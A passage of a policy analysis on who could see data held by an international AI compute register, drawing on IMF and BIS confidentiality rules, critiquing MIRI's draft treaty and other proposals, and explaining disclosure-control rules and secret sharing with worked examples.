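The announcement was believable without those papers because Argentina's official inflation rate was public, and anyone who bought groceries could compare it with shop prices. The government fined statisticians who published rival figures, according to Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment*, but it couldn't fine the Fund. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge an announcement that Varland had misreported its chips, because they would not have seen its declaration.

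### The International Data Hub

The BIS has run the International Data Hub since 2013. The idea came from the 2008 financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG got into trouble, each national supervisor knew what its own banks might lose, but none knew the potential losses across banks in all countries. Michael Hsu, then acting head of a US bank regulator, described the problem in a speech (Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*).

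Suppose three banks in three countries have claims of $4 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion on the same insurer. Each claim might look safe to the supervisor who sees it, but together they come to $12 billion, which may be more than the insurer can pay. Before the crisis, Hsu helped make an early table of such claims, with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer, and found the totals "eye-opening".

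In late 2008, supervisors began to pool data on their banks' 20 largest exposures to each type of borrower, according to *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. The G20 wanted more complete data and gave the task to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. The FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011) proposed a central hub at the BIS. The plan focused on global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

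The banks report to their home-country supervisors, which send the data to the hub. According to *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung 2013), the hub first collected each bank's 50 largest exposures to other institutions, by financial instrument and currency, with a three-day delay. It also collected quarterly figures on each bank's claims by country and sector. FSB (2014) planned to add each bank's largest sources of funding in 2015 and a more detailed balance sheet after that.

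The Federal Reserve's *FR 2510* describes the form on which American banks report part of this information. The banks break down their positions in their 35 most important countries. In 2021 the Federal Reserve estimated that eight banks would each spend 568 hours on every response, or 18,176 hours a year in total, which implies that each bank responds four times a year. By October 2023, according to Hsu, 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions were contributing to at least one of the hub's datasets.

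| Recipient | What it may receive |
|---|---|
| Supervisors in the banks' home countries | regular reports on links between the banks and on their exposures; raw data only on request and with prior consent |
| The IMF, the FSB and the BIS itself | aggregated reports, if all the participating supervisors approve |
| Other institutions, companies and the public | nothing |

Supervisors don't receive a copy of the whole database. Oung's slides list restrictions on access and use, and a reciprocity rule, which normally means that an authority must contribute data to receive any. A governance group oversees the arrangement. Each jurisdiction has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so even the smallest participant can block a change. The FSB wanted the data for supervision and financial stability, so a supervisor that used a report to help its own banks win business would presumably be breaking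 the rules.

Access to the hub's reports widened slowly. When the hub opened, only the participating supervisors could see them (FSB, 2013). A year later, *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy* (Rahmouni-Rousseau, 2014) set out a plan to add central banks and then the three international bodies. The international bodies would receive data on banks' exposures to countries and sectors, but not on their links to other named institutions. Hsu confirms that they were receiving aggregated reports by 2023. According to BIS, these reports go only to designated staff, from time to time, and nobody outside the participating agencies and institutions can have the data.

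The BIS is on Hsu's list of recipients even though it hosts the hub, and most of its economists apparently see only the aggregated reports. A compute register inside an existing organisation could be kept separate from its host in the same way, so that Varland would have to trust a small unit rather than an entire UN agency.

Rahmouni-Rousseau named three ways to get more use out of the hub without weakening confidentiality: aggregation, anonymisation and more analytical capacity at the hub. The third is perhaps the most useful. If the IMF wants to know how a shortage of dollars would affect large banks, hub staff can do the calculation and send only the result. Grid planners could put questions to a compute body in the same way, without seeing a list of sites.

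Hsu gives some evidence that pooling data helped. He says that when fears of a Greek default spread through Europe in 2011, the supervisors' shared report was the only way to see the financial system's exposures as a whole. But he was speaking at the hub's anniversary celebration, and outsiders can't check his claim because the reports are secret.

Secrecy did harm in the same crisis. The FSB's 2011 paper explains that lenders acted defensively because they had little information on which banks had lent to weak governments. European authorities responded in 2010 and 2011 by collecting and publishing banks' exposures to government debt. A confidential hub could have informed the supervisors but would have done little to calm the lenders. However, publishing a bank's large losses may cause a run on it.

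### How central banks mark their banking statistics

The BIS also publishes statistics on banks' international business and protects individual banks much as the Fund does. Banks report to an authority in their own country, usually the central bank, which adds up the figures and sends only national totals to the BIS. According to the reporting guidelines in BIS (2019), banks in 47 reporting countries held about 93% of the world's cross-border bank assets in 2016, so it is unnecessary to recruit every country. Compute statistics could probably also start with the few dozen states that have most of the chips.

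Even a national total can be sensitive, so central banks can mark each figure with one of three codes:

- F (free): anyone may use it, and the BIS may publish it.
- N (not for publication): only eligible institutions may use it. These are the reporting authorities, financial stability authorities from the same countries, and selected international and regional organisations.
- C (confidential): only the BIS may use it.

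If a central bank reports no codes and has not agreed on a rule with the BIS, each of its figures is given the code N. The guidelines encourage central banks to choose the least restrictive code that their national law allows, and recommend a minimum set of data to publish. Central banks can change the codes every quarter, but frequent changes may leave gaps in the published series. In 2011 the BIS was still deciding case by case whether to give restricted data to academics and the IMF when they asked for it (BIS 2011). N would also be a sensible default for a compute register, as long as the treaty named the recipients.

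When the BIS adds up several countries' figures, it also has to choose a code for the total. The total is C if exactly one of the figures is C, or if all of them are. If neither applies, the BIS counts the C and N figures together. The total is N if exactly one figure is restricted in either way, or if all of them are. Any other total is F. For three countries, this gives the following results:

| Varland | Second state | Third state | Total |
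|---|---|---|---|
| C | F | F | C |
| N | F | F | N |
| C | C | F | F |
| C | C | N | N |
| C | C | C | C |

The first row stops readers from subtracting the two free figures to get Varland's. In the third row, readers can work out only the sum of the two confidential figures.

The third row would not be safe enough for AI chips. Suppose Varland has 73,000 H100-equivalents, the second state has 50,000 and the third has 200,000. If the third state's figure is public, anyone can subtract it from the published total of 323,000 and learn that the other two have 123,000 between them. Varland can then subtract its own 73,000 and learn the second state's exact figure. A compute body would need at least three confidential figures in any published total, as well as a test for totals that one large state dominates, because the most worrying readers of its statistics would be rival states.

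### Which rule would suit compute data

The confidentiality rules of the Bank for International Settlements' data hub suit a compute register better than those of the International Monetary Fund. The Fund protects companies by not collecting detailed information about them, but a compute body that did the same could not check anything. The hub collects the details and controls what it releases. However, it has no public procedure for dealing with a member that sends false data, so the Fund is the better model for that. A compute body could combine the two approaches, since the Fund censured Argentina without publishing any confidential data.

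A body that collects data on AI compute would have to change the hub's rules. Unanimity may work among 11 jurisdictions with a common interest in avoiding a banking crisis, but it would probably block most new uses of the data among 50 states that include the United States and China. The founding treaty could instead specify regular reports that need no further vote. Any other report would need consent only from the states whose entries it might reveal.

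The regular reports should also contain less information than the hub's. The hub's reports show supervisors how banks in different countries depend on each other, which helps them protect their own banks. But a state that learned which developer rents chips at which foreign site could use that information for espionage. Pooled data on users would still be valuable. Suppose one AI developer rents 28,000 chips at Varland's harbour site and the same number in each of three other countries. Each government sees only 28,000, while the secretariat can see the total of 112,000. It could report that total to all four governments without giving any of them the site addresses in the other three countries.

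Checking would also have to be stricter, because a state that declares its own chips has much more reason to cheat than the supervisors who send data to the hub. Those supervisors have authority over the banks and little reason to hide problems from each other. The BIS guidelines suggest comparing "mirror data" from two sides of the same transaction, such as a lender's assets and a borrower's debts. A compute body could compare export records with declarations. Varland declares 62,000 chips of all types. If exporters' records show 70,000 shipped there, Varland would have to explain the other 8,000, some of which may have broken or gone to another country.

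An international body that collects data on AI compute would need a much faster procedure than the Fund's. The Fund took 18 months to censure Argentina, long enough for a developer to finish a forbidden training run and start another. Giving a state one month to answer the Managing Director seems reasonable, but giving the Board up to 90 days to consider a report seems too long, at least when the body is enforcing a limit on training.

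The announcement would also need slightly more detail than the Fund's, because outsiders have no equivalent of shop prices to check the declaration against. The body could name the incorrect line of the declaration and give the rough size of the error, for example that Varland had understated its chip count by 20% to 40%. Other states could then judge how serious the error was without learning the count itself.

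Penalties would be harder to copy. The Fund can threaten to stop lending to a state, but a compute body would have no money to withhold. It could apply the hub's principle of reciprocity by no longer sending its reports to states that misreport. Varland might take that threat seriously, but a large state with good satellites and spies could do without the reports.

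## What proposals for an AI compute body say about secrecy

Researchers who propose a body to track AI chips tend to write much more about what data it would collect than about who could read it. The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and they admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

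### What states would declare under the MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval for runs above 10²². To enforce this, it requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

That limit is low enough to cover some university laboratories and small companies. Varland's air base, which has 75 times as much computing power, would also be covered, because the draft has no exemption for military sites. The draft does allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners.

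Each state would submit a register of chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and describe how they are connected. States would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and a leaked notice would be valuable to thieves.

The rules for training runs are even more intrusive. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer's state must give the secretariat supervised access to all the code and training data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the training site. They may not take away data or storage devices, and the secretariat must log access to the data.

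### All the data for Washington and Beijing

Several clauses require confidentiality. The secretariat must take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Reports on banned research must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

Article X requires the secretariat to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything from them. Varland's whole register would therefore go to both governments, along with the monitoring data and inspection results. The rule on pertinence would protect only what an inspector sees but leaves out of the report.

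The draft doesn't restrict what the two governments may do with the data, whereas the chemical weapons rules let recipients use data only for treaty purposes. An American official could therefore use Varland's register to set the terms of Varland's next export licence.

Varland would also have a more serious worry, that the register would give two military powers a list of targets and the capacity of each. Article XII lets states take military action, as a last resort, against data centres they believe are being used to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The commentary on the draft counts it as an advantage that large, declared sites are easier to disable.

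The rule against filtering also conflicts with other parts of the draft:

- The secretariat can demand copies of a model during training, yet Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.
- Intelligence services are supposed to trust the secretariat with what they know. If Britain sent it evidence of a hidden Chinese data centre, the secretariat would have to pass the evidence to China.
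- The secretariat must protect the identity of whistleblowers, but a report that accuses the United States or China would go to the accused government.

A lawyer could probably defend the first and third promises by arguing that a specific rule overrides a general one. The second is harder to defend because the draft has no specific rule protecting intelligence sources. The draft's commentary mentions the usual solution, which is to bar anyone from passing on shared intelligence without the supplying agency's permission, but the treaty text doesn't adopt this rule.

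### The version on the book's website

Another version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Article X* of this version has nearly the same secrecy and whistleblower clauses but no rule that sends everything to the United States and China. *Article III* also describes a quite different council.

| | Website version | 2025 paper |
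|---|---|---|
| Governing board | 15 states, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council | the United States and China, which may admit others |
| Ordinary decisions | majority vote | consensus |
| Veto over the secretariat | none for a single state | one for each board member |
| Inspectors at suspected sites | officials of the agency | people approved by the inspected state and the state that asked for the visit |
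| Recall of the director-general | two-thirds majority | apparently consensus |
| Automatic access to all data | no state | the United States and China |

Varland should prefer the website version. Its inspectors would work for an international agency, and its register would not automatically go to any other government. But the United States and China might well refuse those terms. Scher and colleagues believe that both will insist on having their own analysts check compliance, and they are probably right, since neither would rely on a secretariat for its security. Still, the two powers need full data mainly about each other. The paper doesn't explain why they should also receive every entry from a country with 73,000 H100-equivalents, when the secretariat could send them a summary and release the details if a question arose.

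The paper also describes a milder first step on one hypothetical path towards the full treaty. The United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of their data centres but no algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have above agreed thresholds. Varland could then report that it has three data centres and withhold the rest of its form.

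### People who report false declarations

Both versions protect anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member state credible information about a violation, such as concealed chips, undeclared data centres or falsified declarations. Suppose a customs official in Varland knows that the government left 6,000 chips out of its register. She could report this through an anonymous channel, and any non-disclosure agreement that forbade it would be void. Firing, threatening or prosecuting her would violate the treaty. Other states would have to offer her and her family asylum.

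These protections go well beyond the nuclear rules, which, as Scher and colleagues point out, do not protect informants from government retaliation. But the new protections depend on the accused state's cooperation. Varland would have to protect an official who had just exposed it, and asylum helps only someone who can leave the country.

Anonymity may also fail at the most important sites. If an engineer reports a secret Chinese data centre that only twelve people know exists, China could probably identify the engineer from the report alone. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, China would receive that report. The draft also covers disclosures to a member state, so the engineer could go straight to the American government instead, but China would find it hard to distinguish that from spying. The commentary acknowledges that governments might similarly see paying whistleblowers as bribing their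 citizens to defect.

The clauses protect people who report to the coalition or a government, but not people who go to a newspaper. It is also unclear whether they help the secretariat's own staff. They cover an inspector who reports that Varland is hiding chips. But an inspector who believes, as Brendan Whelan did at the chemical weapons body, that the secretariat left contrary evidence out of a report would have to argue that the omission breached the treaty or posed a serious risk of human extinction. Neither version offers that inspector an independent panel.

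### The director-general's power to publish

Article XIII covers tests that the secretariat runs on AI models. States may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results. The third paragraph lets the secretariat share "detailed information" with states or the public whenever the director-general judges that doing so "may be necessary" to lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It* contains the same power.

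This is a very low bar. The director-general only has to judge that publication may be necessary, not show that it is, and any reduction in the risk would be enough. The clause doesn't require the director-general to warn the affected state, hear its objections or remove trade secrets first.

It is less clear which information the clause covers. It comes at the end of an article on model tests, so a cautious reader would limit it to test results. But the phrase "detailed information" is not limited that way, so a bold director-general could apply it to chip registers as well. On that reading, almost any serious violation would qualify. Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, and the preamble warns that superintelligence would kill everyone. A director-general who found a forbidden training run in Varland could cite both to justify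 publishing the whole file.

In the 2025 paper, the United States and China can each veto the secretariat's decisions, so either could stop a release that it heard about in time. After a release, they could recall the director-general, but apparently only if both agreed. Varland has no veto and could only complain to those two countries. This gives the weakest protection to small states and the strongest to the two countries with the most to hide. China could veto the publication of evidence against it, but the United States would already have that evidence, and no clause would stop the United States from publishing it.

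The website version gives no single state a veto. Its council oversees the secretariat and approves its recommendations, but a decision to publish may not count as a recommendation, so the director-general might be free to publish without the council's approval. Ten of the 15 members could then vote to recall the director-general, but the information would already be public.

The draft puts more safeguards on emergency changes to the limits on training. The director-general may tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Publishing confidential information needs no such approval, even though it is harder to reverse. A better clause might let the director-general warn the public of a danger at once, but require a quick vote before releasing confidential details.

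Scher and colleagues acknowledge an "inherent tension" between the secrecy rules and one official's power to release a state's details to the public. They respond that the International Atomic Energy Agency also has a confidentiality rule and still publishes regular, detailed reports. This is only partly reassuring, because the Agency's rules give no single official a similar power.

### Reports from companies and chipmakers

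Under some proposals, companies would supply the data. Krawec suggests that AI developers or data-centre operators send hardware inventory reports privately to a central authority. The reports would cover processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as AI chips. Krawec argues that developers may be more willing to take part if the reports stay confidential, but offers no evidence on how much difference confidentiality would make.

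Krawec rates the idea low in feasibility because it needs an authority with the power to compel companies. A public database of news, patents and shipping information rates high because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary public reporting by developers falls in between. Open information is therefore the quickest to get, but a compute body would learn little from it about a company that wanted to avoid disclosure.

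The proposal leaves open whether a company's own government would see its report. A US cloud company with chips in Varland might have to file with the central authority, and Varland, the United States or both might demand a copy.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry to which chipmakers would report how many advanced chips they make, the chips' technical specifications and who buys them. The registry would give national regulators "shared visibility" of this information. Governments could use it to refuse export licences to companies with suspicious records, and could punish misreporting with fines or loss of market access. A second registry would use serial numbers to track each chip's owners, locations and declared uses.

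Chipmakers have less reason than Varland to understate Varland's stock, and inspectors could check the chipmakers' reports against factory logs and customs papers. But Varland would no longer control who learns the size of its stock. Even if a country that buys all its chips abroad negotiated strong confidentiality rules for its own declaration, the sales records would still show its total, and the officials who decide on its next export licence would see them.

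### Registers that lean towards openness

*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium. The G7 would back it, but any country could join. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location, computing power, users and type of work. Each year the consortium would publish the world's total compute and a projection of its growth.

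CFG's stated aim is transparency about who controls compute and who has access to it, but CFG does not specify who should receive this information. The public gets the annual report, while the member states that jointly govern the consortium might get everything, including the names of users. The proposal contains no confidentiality rule that would determine who can see what.

CFG also hopes that the registry will make it easier to set up a later organisation to manage access to compute. A state might willingly report its clusters to help write voluntary standards, and the later body might then use the same data to decide who may buy more chips. A rule limiting the data to its original purpose would prevent this, and the consortium would probably need such a rule to attract China, whose participation CFG considers essential.

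The proposed non-profit register OHGOOD (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database) would go further, with full publication as the preferred starting point. Access could instead be limited to vetted researchers, to all member states, or to each state for its own chips. Full publication is fairly reasonable because the basic register would record who owns or rents chips but not which building they are in, and more precise locations could stay restricted. A public record of rentals would still expose the main tenant of Varland's harbour site to its rivals.

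### Certifying countries instead of data centres

An international body can also protect data by never holding it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whole countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met international standards. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling chips to those countries.

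The organisation would look at Varland's laws and the work of its regulator, and would not necessarily need the number of chips at the harbour site. Trager and colleagues argue that this approach would ease the concerns of states with leading AI companies about the spread of their technology. They warn that governments may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain the secrets of foreign laboratories, which is harder if the organisation doesn't have them.

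Checking is weaker under this plan. A certifier can find out that Varland's regulator has too few staff, but if the regulator is helping the government hide chips, its files will show nothing wrong. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude the air base. These weaknesses might be acceptable for safety standards, but the plan would not work for a limit on training that rivals expect each other to break.

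The arrangement could also treat countries unequally. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies directly for states that want this, which would help developing countries without an expert regulator. Companies in those countries would then give their data to an international body, while American companies would deal only with American officials. Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring a registry of who owns specialised AI hardware, with a unique ID for each piece. This would involve collecting some of the data that certification avoids collecting.

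*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines the two approaches. An international agency would monitor national regulators, and only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. A chip registry would support the import rule. For domestic audits, Belfield suggests anonymised usage reports. One method is to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, which would fail to respond in time if they were busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. A competitor with enough of these results could still work out how busy a site is.

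*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) also proposes keeping sensitive records in national registries, though these would list AI models instead of chips. The registries would be "pragmatically confidential and secure" and able to work with those of other countries.

### Tiers of trust for AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, already face a small version of this problem. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the concern that companies may not want sensitive model data to circulate among several countries. A network of institutes can save a company from answering the same questions repeatedly, but the answers could then leak from more places.

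Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes sorting information into three tiers. If sharing something would be useful, officials choose its tier by asking whether it could be proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

| Tier | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | share by default | testing standards, definitions of AI incidents, lessons on running an institute |
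| "Gray area" | decide case by case | early research results, detailed testing methods, test results for released models |
| "High trust" | don't share with the whole network, though perhaps with close allies | cyberattacks on AI companies, test results for unreleased models, model weights |

The two questions are easy to apply to chip inventories, which Thurnherr does not discuss. The definition of an H100-equivalent would belong in the first tier. Varland's national total would probably fall in the second, since it isn't obviously one company's property but might interest a rival. Chip counts and users at each site would go in the third.

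In this scheme, test results move from the third tier to the second when the company releases the model. A compute body could treat planned construction the same way. Varland's 150 MW extension would need strict protection while competitors could still bid for the land, and much less once the building was open.

The third tier would be harder for a compute body to copy. An institute belongs to one government, which can choose which allies receive a sensitive file. A compute body serves all its members, so if it gave Varland's entries only to Varland's allies, the other members would stop trusting it. Varland would have to send the entries to its allies itself.

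Thurnherr expects the tiers to need frequent revision. Companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, but this is less of a reason for caution once the law can force them to report. Compulsory declarations under a treaty would be a weaker reason to loosen the rules, because a state can break a reporting duty more easily than a company can.

### Leaks, distrust and capture

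Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They would reduce the risk by not collecting sensitive information where possible and by strictly guarding the rest. But limiting collection is hard to reconcile with their plan's register of serial numbers and full access to training code. They also argue that racing to superintelligence would be far more dangerous than a leak. Anyone who accepts their view of the danger should find this convincing. A body that only wants better statistics could not rely on this argument, because it would have to justify each risk by a much smaller benefit.

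Distrust between the great powers shapes most of these designs. In response, the 2025 MIRI paper proposes giving both powers all the data, while Trager and colleagues propose leaving company data with national regulators. The first approach suits two rivals that need evidence because each fears a secret training run by the other. The second suits countries that only want common safety standards and can accept some doubt.

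Powerful states might also capture the body. Scher and colleagues more or less accept this risk, since they want the governing board to reflect who has power over AI. Trager and colleagues would try to keep the body to its mandate by giving board seats to technical experts, civil society and states that have no leading AI companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the nuclear and chemical bodies have struggled to enforce their rules against powerful or uncooperative states.

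A related objection is that tracking chips and monitoring researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is worse, because it might give one to ten people control of superintelligence. They add that joint control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse. But their draft puts two governments in control and doesn't limit how those governments use the data, so these safeguards would offer little protection unless the draft were changed.

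### Breaches, retention and exceptions

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that systems for sharing security information have enforceable handling rules, tiers of access and restrictions on use. It also recommends treating such a system as a valuable target for attackers. None of the proposals for a chip register meets all of these recommendations yet.

| Proposal | Procedure after a leak | How long the body keeps data | Exception to secrecy |
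|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, both versions | only if someone exposes a whistleblower | not specified | risk of human extinction |
| Hardware inventory reports | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Global Compute Registry | not specified | not specified | no secrecy rule to make exceptions to |
| Compute supply registry | penalties for false reports, none for leaks | not specified | regulators already share the data |

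Short policy papers can't be expected to contain a full legal code, and Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes. But some of the gaps would be hard to fill in an annex. If an American newspaper published Varland's register, Varland could raise a concern under the draft's dispute procedure. The United States would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The case would then go to the council, where the United States could block any finding against itself.

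With an update every 90 days, the secretariat would have about 20 registers from Varland after five years. Together they would show how fast Varland builds, which suppliers it depends on and how it reacts to export controls. A state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and give up or disable its large clusters, but the draft doesn't require anyone to delete the files on that state.

The exceptions fit extreme cases better than ordinary ones. The MIRI draft lets the director-general act against the risk of extinction, and a state that attacks a data centre must publicly identify the activities and assets it targeted. If a state only makes a false declaration, the council can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft doesn't specify how much the council must tell the other members when it asks them to impose sanctions. If Varland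 had hidden 6,000 old chips, the other members might have to decide whether to punish it without learning what it had done.

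## Publishing totals and checking declarations without revealing entries

A compute body that keeps its members' entries secret still has to publish useful totals and give members some assurance that nobody is cheating. It can do both to a degree without showing anyone a full declaration. Statistical offices have rules for deciding which totals are safe to publish. Cryptographers have designed ways to add up figures without revealing them, to seal a declaration so that its owner can't rewrite it, and to check data inside a computer that nobody can look into.

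### When a total gives away an entry

Suppose three companies operate all the AI chips in a region. They have 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 chips, and the body publishes only the total of 100,000. The second company can subtract its own 15,000 and learn that the largest company has at most 85,000. That is 6.25% above the true figure, close enough to be useful to a competitor.

Statistical offices can screen for such cases with the p% rule. sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), recommends it over the alternatives. If X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, the total is unsafe when

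X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

With p set at 10, the left side is 100,000 − 80,000 − 15,000 = 5,000 and the right side is 8,000. Since 5,000 is less than 8,000, the body should withhold the total. The rule is based on the second-largest company's estimate of the largest company's chip count because no other single company can make a closer one. The smallest company can work out only that the largest has at most 95,000 chips, which is almost 19% above the true figure.

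Simpler rules would not prevent this problem. The usual minimum of three contributors would allow this total to be published. The EU's minimum of three sites is weaker still, because all three could belong to one company. Some offices also withhold a total if one contributor accounts for more than, say, 90% of it. sdctools illustrates the flaw in this rule with a total of 100,000 in which the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes, but the second contributor can estimate the largest contribution to within 2%.

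Varland's national total fails the 10% test. The US cloud company at the inland site could subtract its own 31,800 H100-equivalents from the total of 73,000 and learn that the harbour site has at most 41,200, which is within 3% of the true figure. The body would have to withhold the total or get a waiver from the harbour site's owner, which the handbook's rules allow. A world total would probably be safer. If the largest state had 60% of the world's chips and the second 15%, the remaining 25% would be well above the 6% that the rule requires.

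### Why the body has to hide a second figure

Withholding one figure achieves little if readers can calculate it from the others. Suppose the body publishes a regional total of 400,000 H100-equivalents and figures of 250,000 and 77,000 for two of the region's three countries, but withholds the figure for the third, Varland. Readers can calculate Varland's figure by subtraction: 400,000 − 250,000 − 77,000 = 73,000.

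The body therefore has to hide a second figure, a step statisticians call secondary suppression. If it also removes the 77,000, the public learns only that the two countries have 150,000 between them. But the second country's government can still subtract its own figure to find Varland's. The Bank for International Settlements' rule for totals has the same flaw. To protect Varland from its neighbours, the body would have to hide all three national figures and publish only the regional total.

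Tables with several rows and columns leak information in less obvious ways. In this example, adapted from the handbook, the body has hidden every entry and published only the totals.

| | Newer chips | Older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | hidden | hidden | 70,000 |
| Country B | hidden | hidden | 30,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Country B has 30,000 chips in total, so it can't have more than 30,000 newer ones. Country A must therefore have at least 30,000 of the 60,000 newer chips. A statistical office can calculate such a range for every hidden entry before it publishes a table, and check that the range is wide enough. For the three companies with 100,000 chips between them, readers should not be able to work out that the hidden total is below 103,000. If they could, the second-largest company could subtract its own 15,000 chips and estimate the largest company's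 number to within 10%.

The body would also have to check its tables against each other. If it hides Varland's figure in a table by region but prints it in a table by chip type, readers can still find the figure.

These extra blanks can remove a lot of information. sdctools reports a test on a table with 148,140 entries in which one algorithm's secondary suppressions hid 10.6% of the entries and 3.9% of the total value. A cruder algorithm hid 16% of the entries and 23% of the value. A compute body's tables would be much smaller, so its staff could probably find the best pattern of blanks every time. But so few states hold most of the chips that even the best pattern might leave many blanks. The body could instead publish ranges, such as "50,000 to 100,000". The handbook notes that most users are thought to prefer actual figures. A range seems acceptable for H100-equivalents, though, because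 they are approximate anyway.

sdctools also insists that offices keep the value of p secret. A reader who knows that p is 10 and sees a blank can infer that everyone outside the top two has less than 10% of what the largest contributor has. This would be awkward for a treaty body, because states would want to read the rules before they join. The treaty could name the rule and let a few auditors from member states check the number.

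### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Suppression protects entries from readers of the tables, but the secretariat still holds every entry, and a spy or a hacker could steal them. Secret sharing lets states calculate a total without giving their figures to anyone. Each state splits its figure into random parts and hands them out, so that no recipient has enough to reconstruct it.

Suppose Varland has 73,000 H100-equivalents, a second state has 50,000 and a third has 200,000. They agree to do all sums modulo 1,000,000, so that 1,050,000 counts as 50,000. Each state splits its figure into three parts, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the figure. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two states.

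| | Part held by Varland | Part held by second state | Part held by third state | Total on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varland's figure | 412,000 | 905,000 | 756,000 | 73,000 |
| Second state's figure | 138,000 | 620,000 | 292,000 | 50,000 |
| Third state's figure | 871,000 | 64,000 | 265,000 | 200,000 |
| Sum of parts held | 421,000 | 589,000 | 313,000 | 323,000 |

Each state then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 1,323,000, or 323,000 on the dial, which is the correct total. The third state has seen only one part of Varland's figure, 756,000, which is a random number. From that part and the announced sums, the third state can learn only what it could already work out from the total and its own figure, that the other two states have 123,000 between them.

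With only two states, each can work out the other's entry from the total. If Varland and the second state calculate that they have 123,000 chips together, Varland can subtract its own 73,000 and learn that the other has 50,000. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because Varland needs only the total and its own figure. An agreement between just the United States and China would therefore gain nothing from adding up their chips this way.

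A total or average reveals less about each participant when more take part. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much an average salary reveals about one contributor's pay. With at least five honest participants besides the attacker and the target, the attacker's uncertainty about the target's salary fell by less than 5%. Reducing the loss to 1% took 24 such participants. But chip stocks are much less evenly spread than salaries, so a compute body shouldn't rely on these numbers. The total for the companies with 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 chips is just as revealing if they calculate it by secret sharing. The body would still need the p% rule, and since nobody sees the entries, the participants would have to run that test on the random parts as well, which is possible but more complicated than adding.

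Repeating the calculation also leaks information. If fifty states publish a combined total in March and all except Varland publish another in June, subtracting the second total from the first gives roughly Varland's stock. Baccarini and colleagues found that two calculations reveal least when half the participants change between them. A treaty body could hardly arrange that, so it might have to delay publication whenever a single state joins or leaves.

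The more serious weakness is that secret sharing can't detect a false entry. If Varland enters 53,000 instead of 73,000, the total is 303,000, which looks normal. Software can reject an impossible entry, such as a negative number of chips, but it can't verify a plausible one. Secret sharing therefore works much better for producing statistics than for checking compliance.

### The Boston wage-gap study

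Employers in Boston have used a variant of secret sharing to measure pay gaps. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted salary totals by gender, ethnicity and type of job, but at first no outside organisation would risk receiving the raw data. Boston University then built a web page that any company could use from an ordinary browser.

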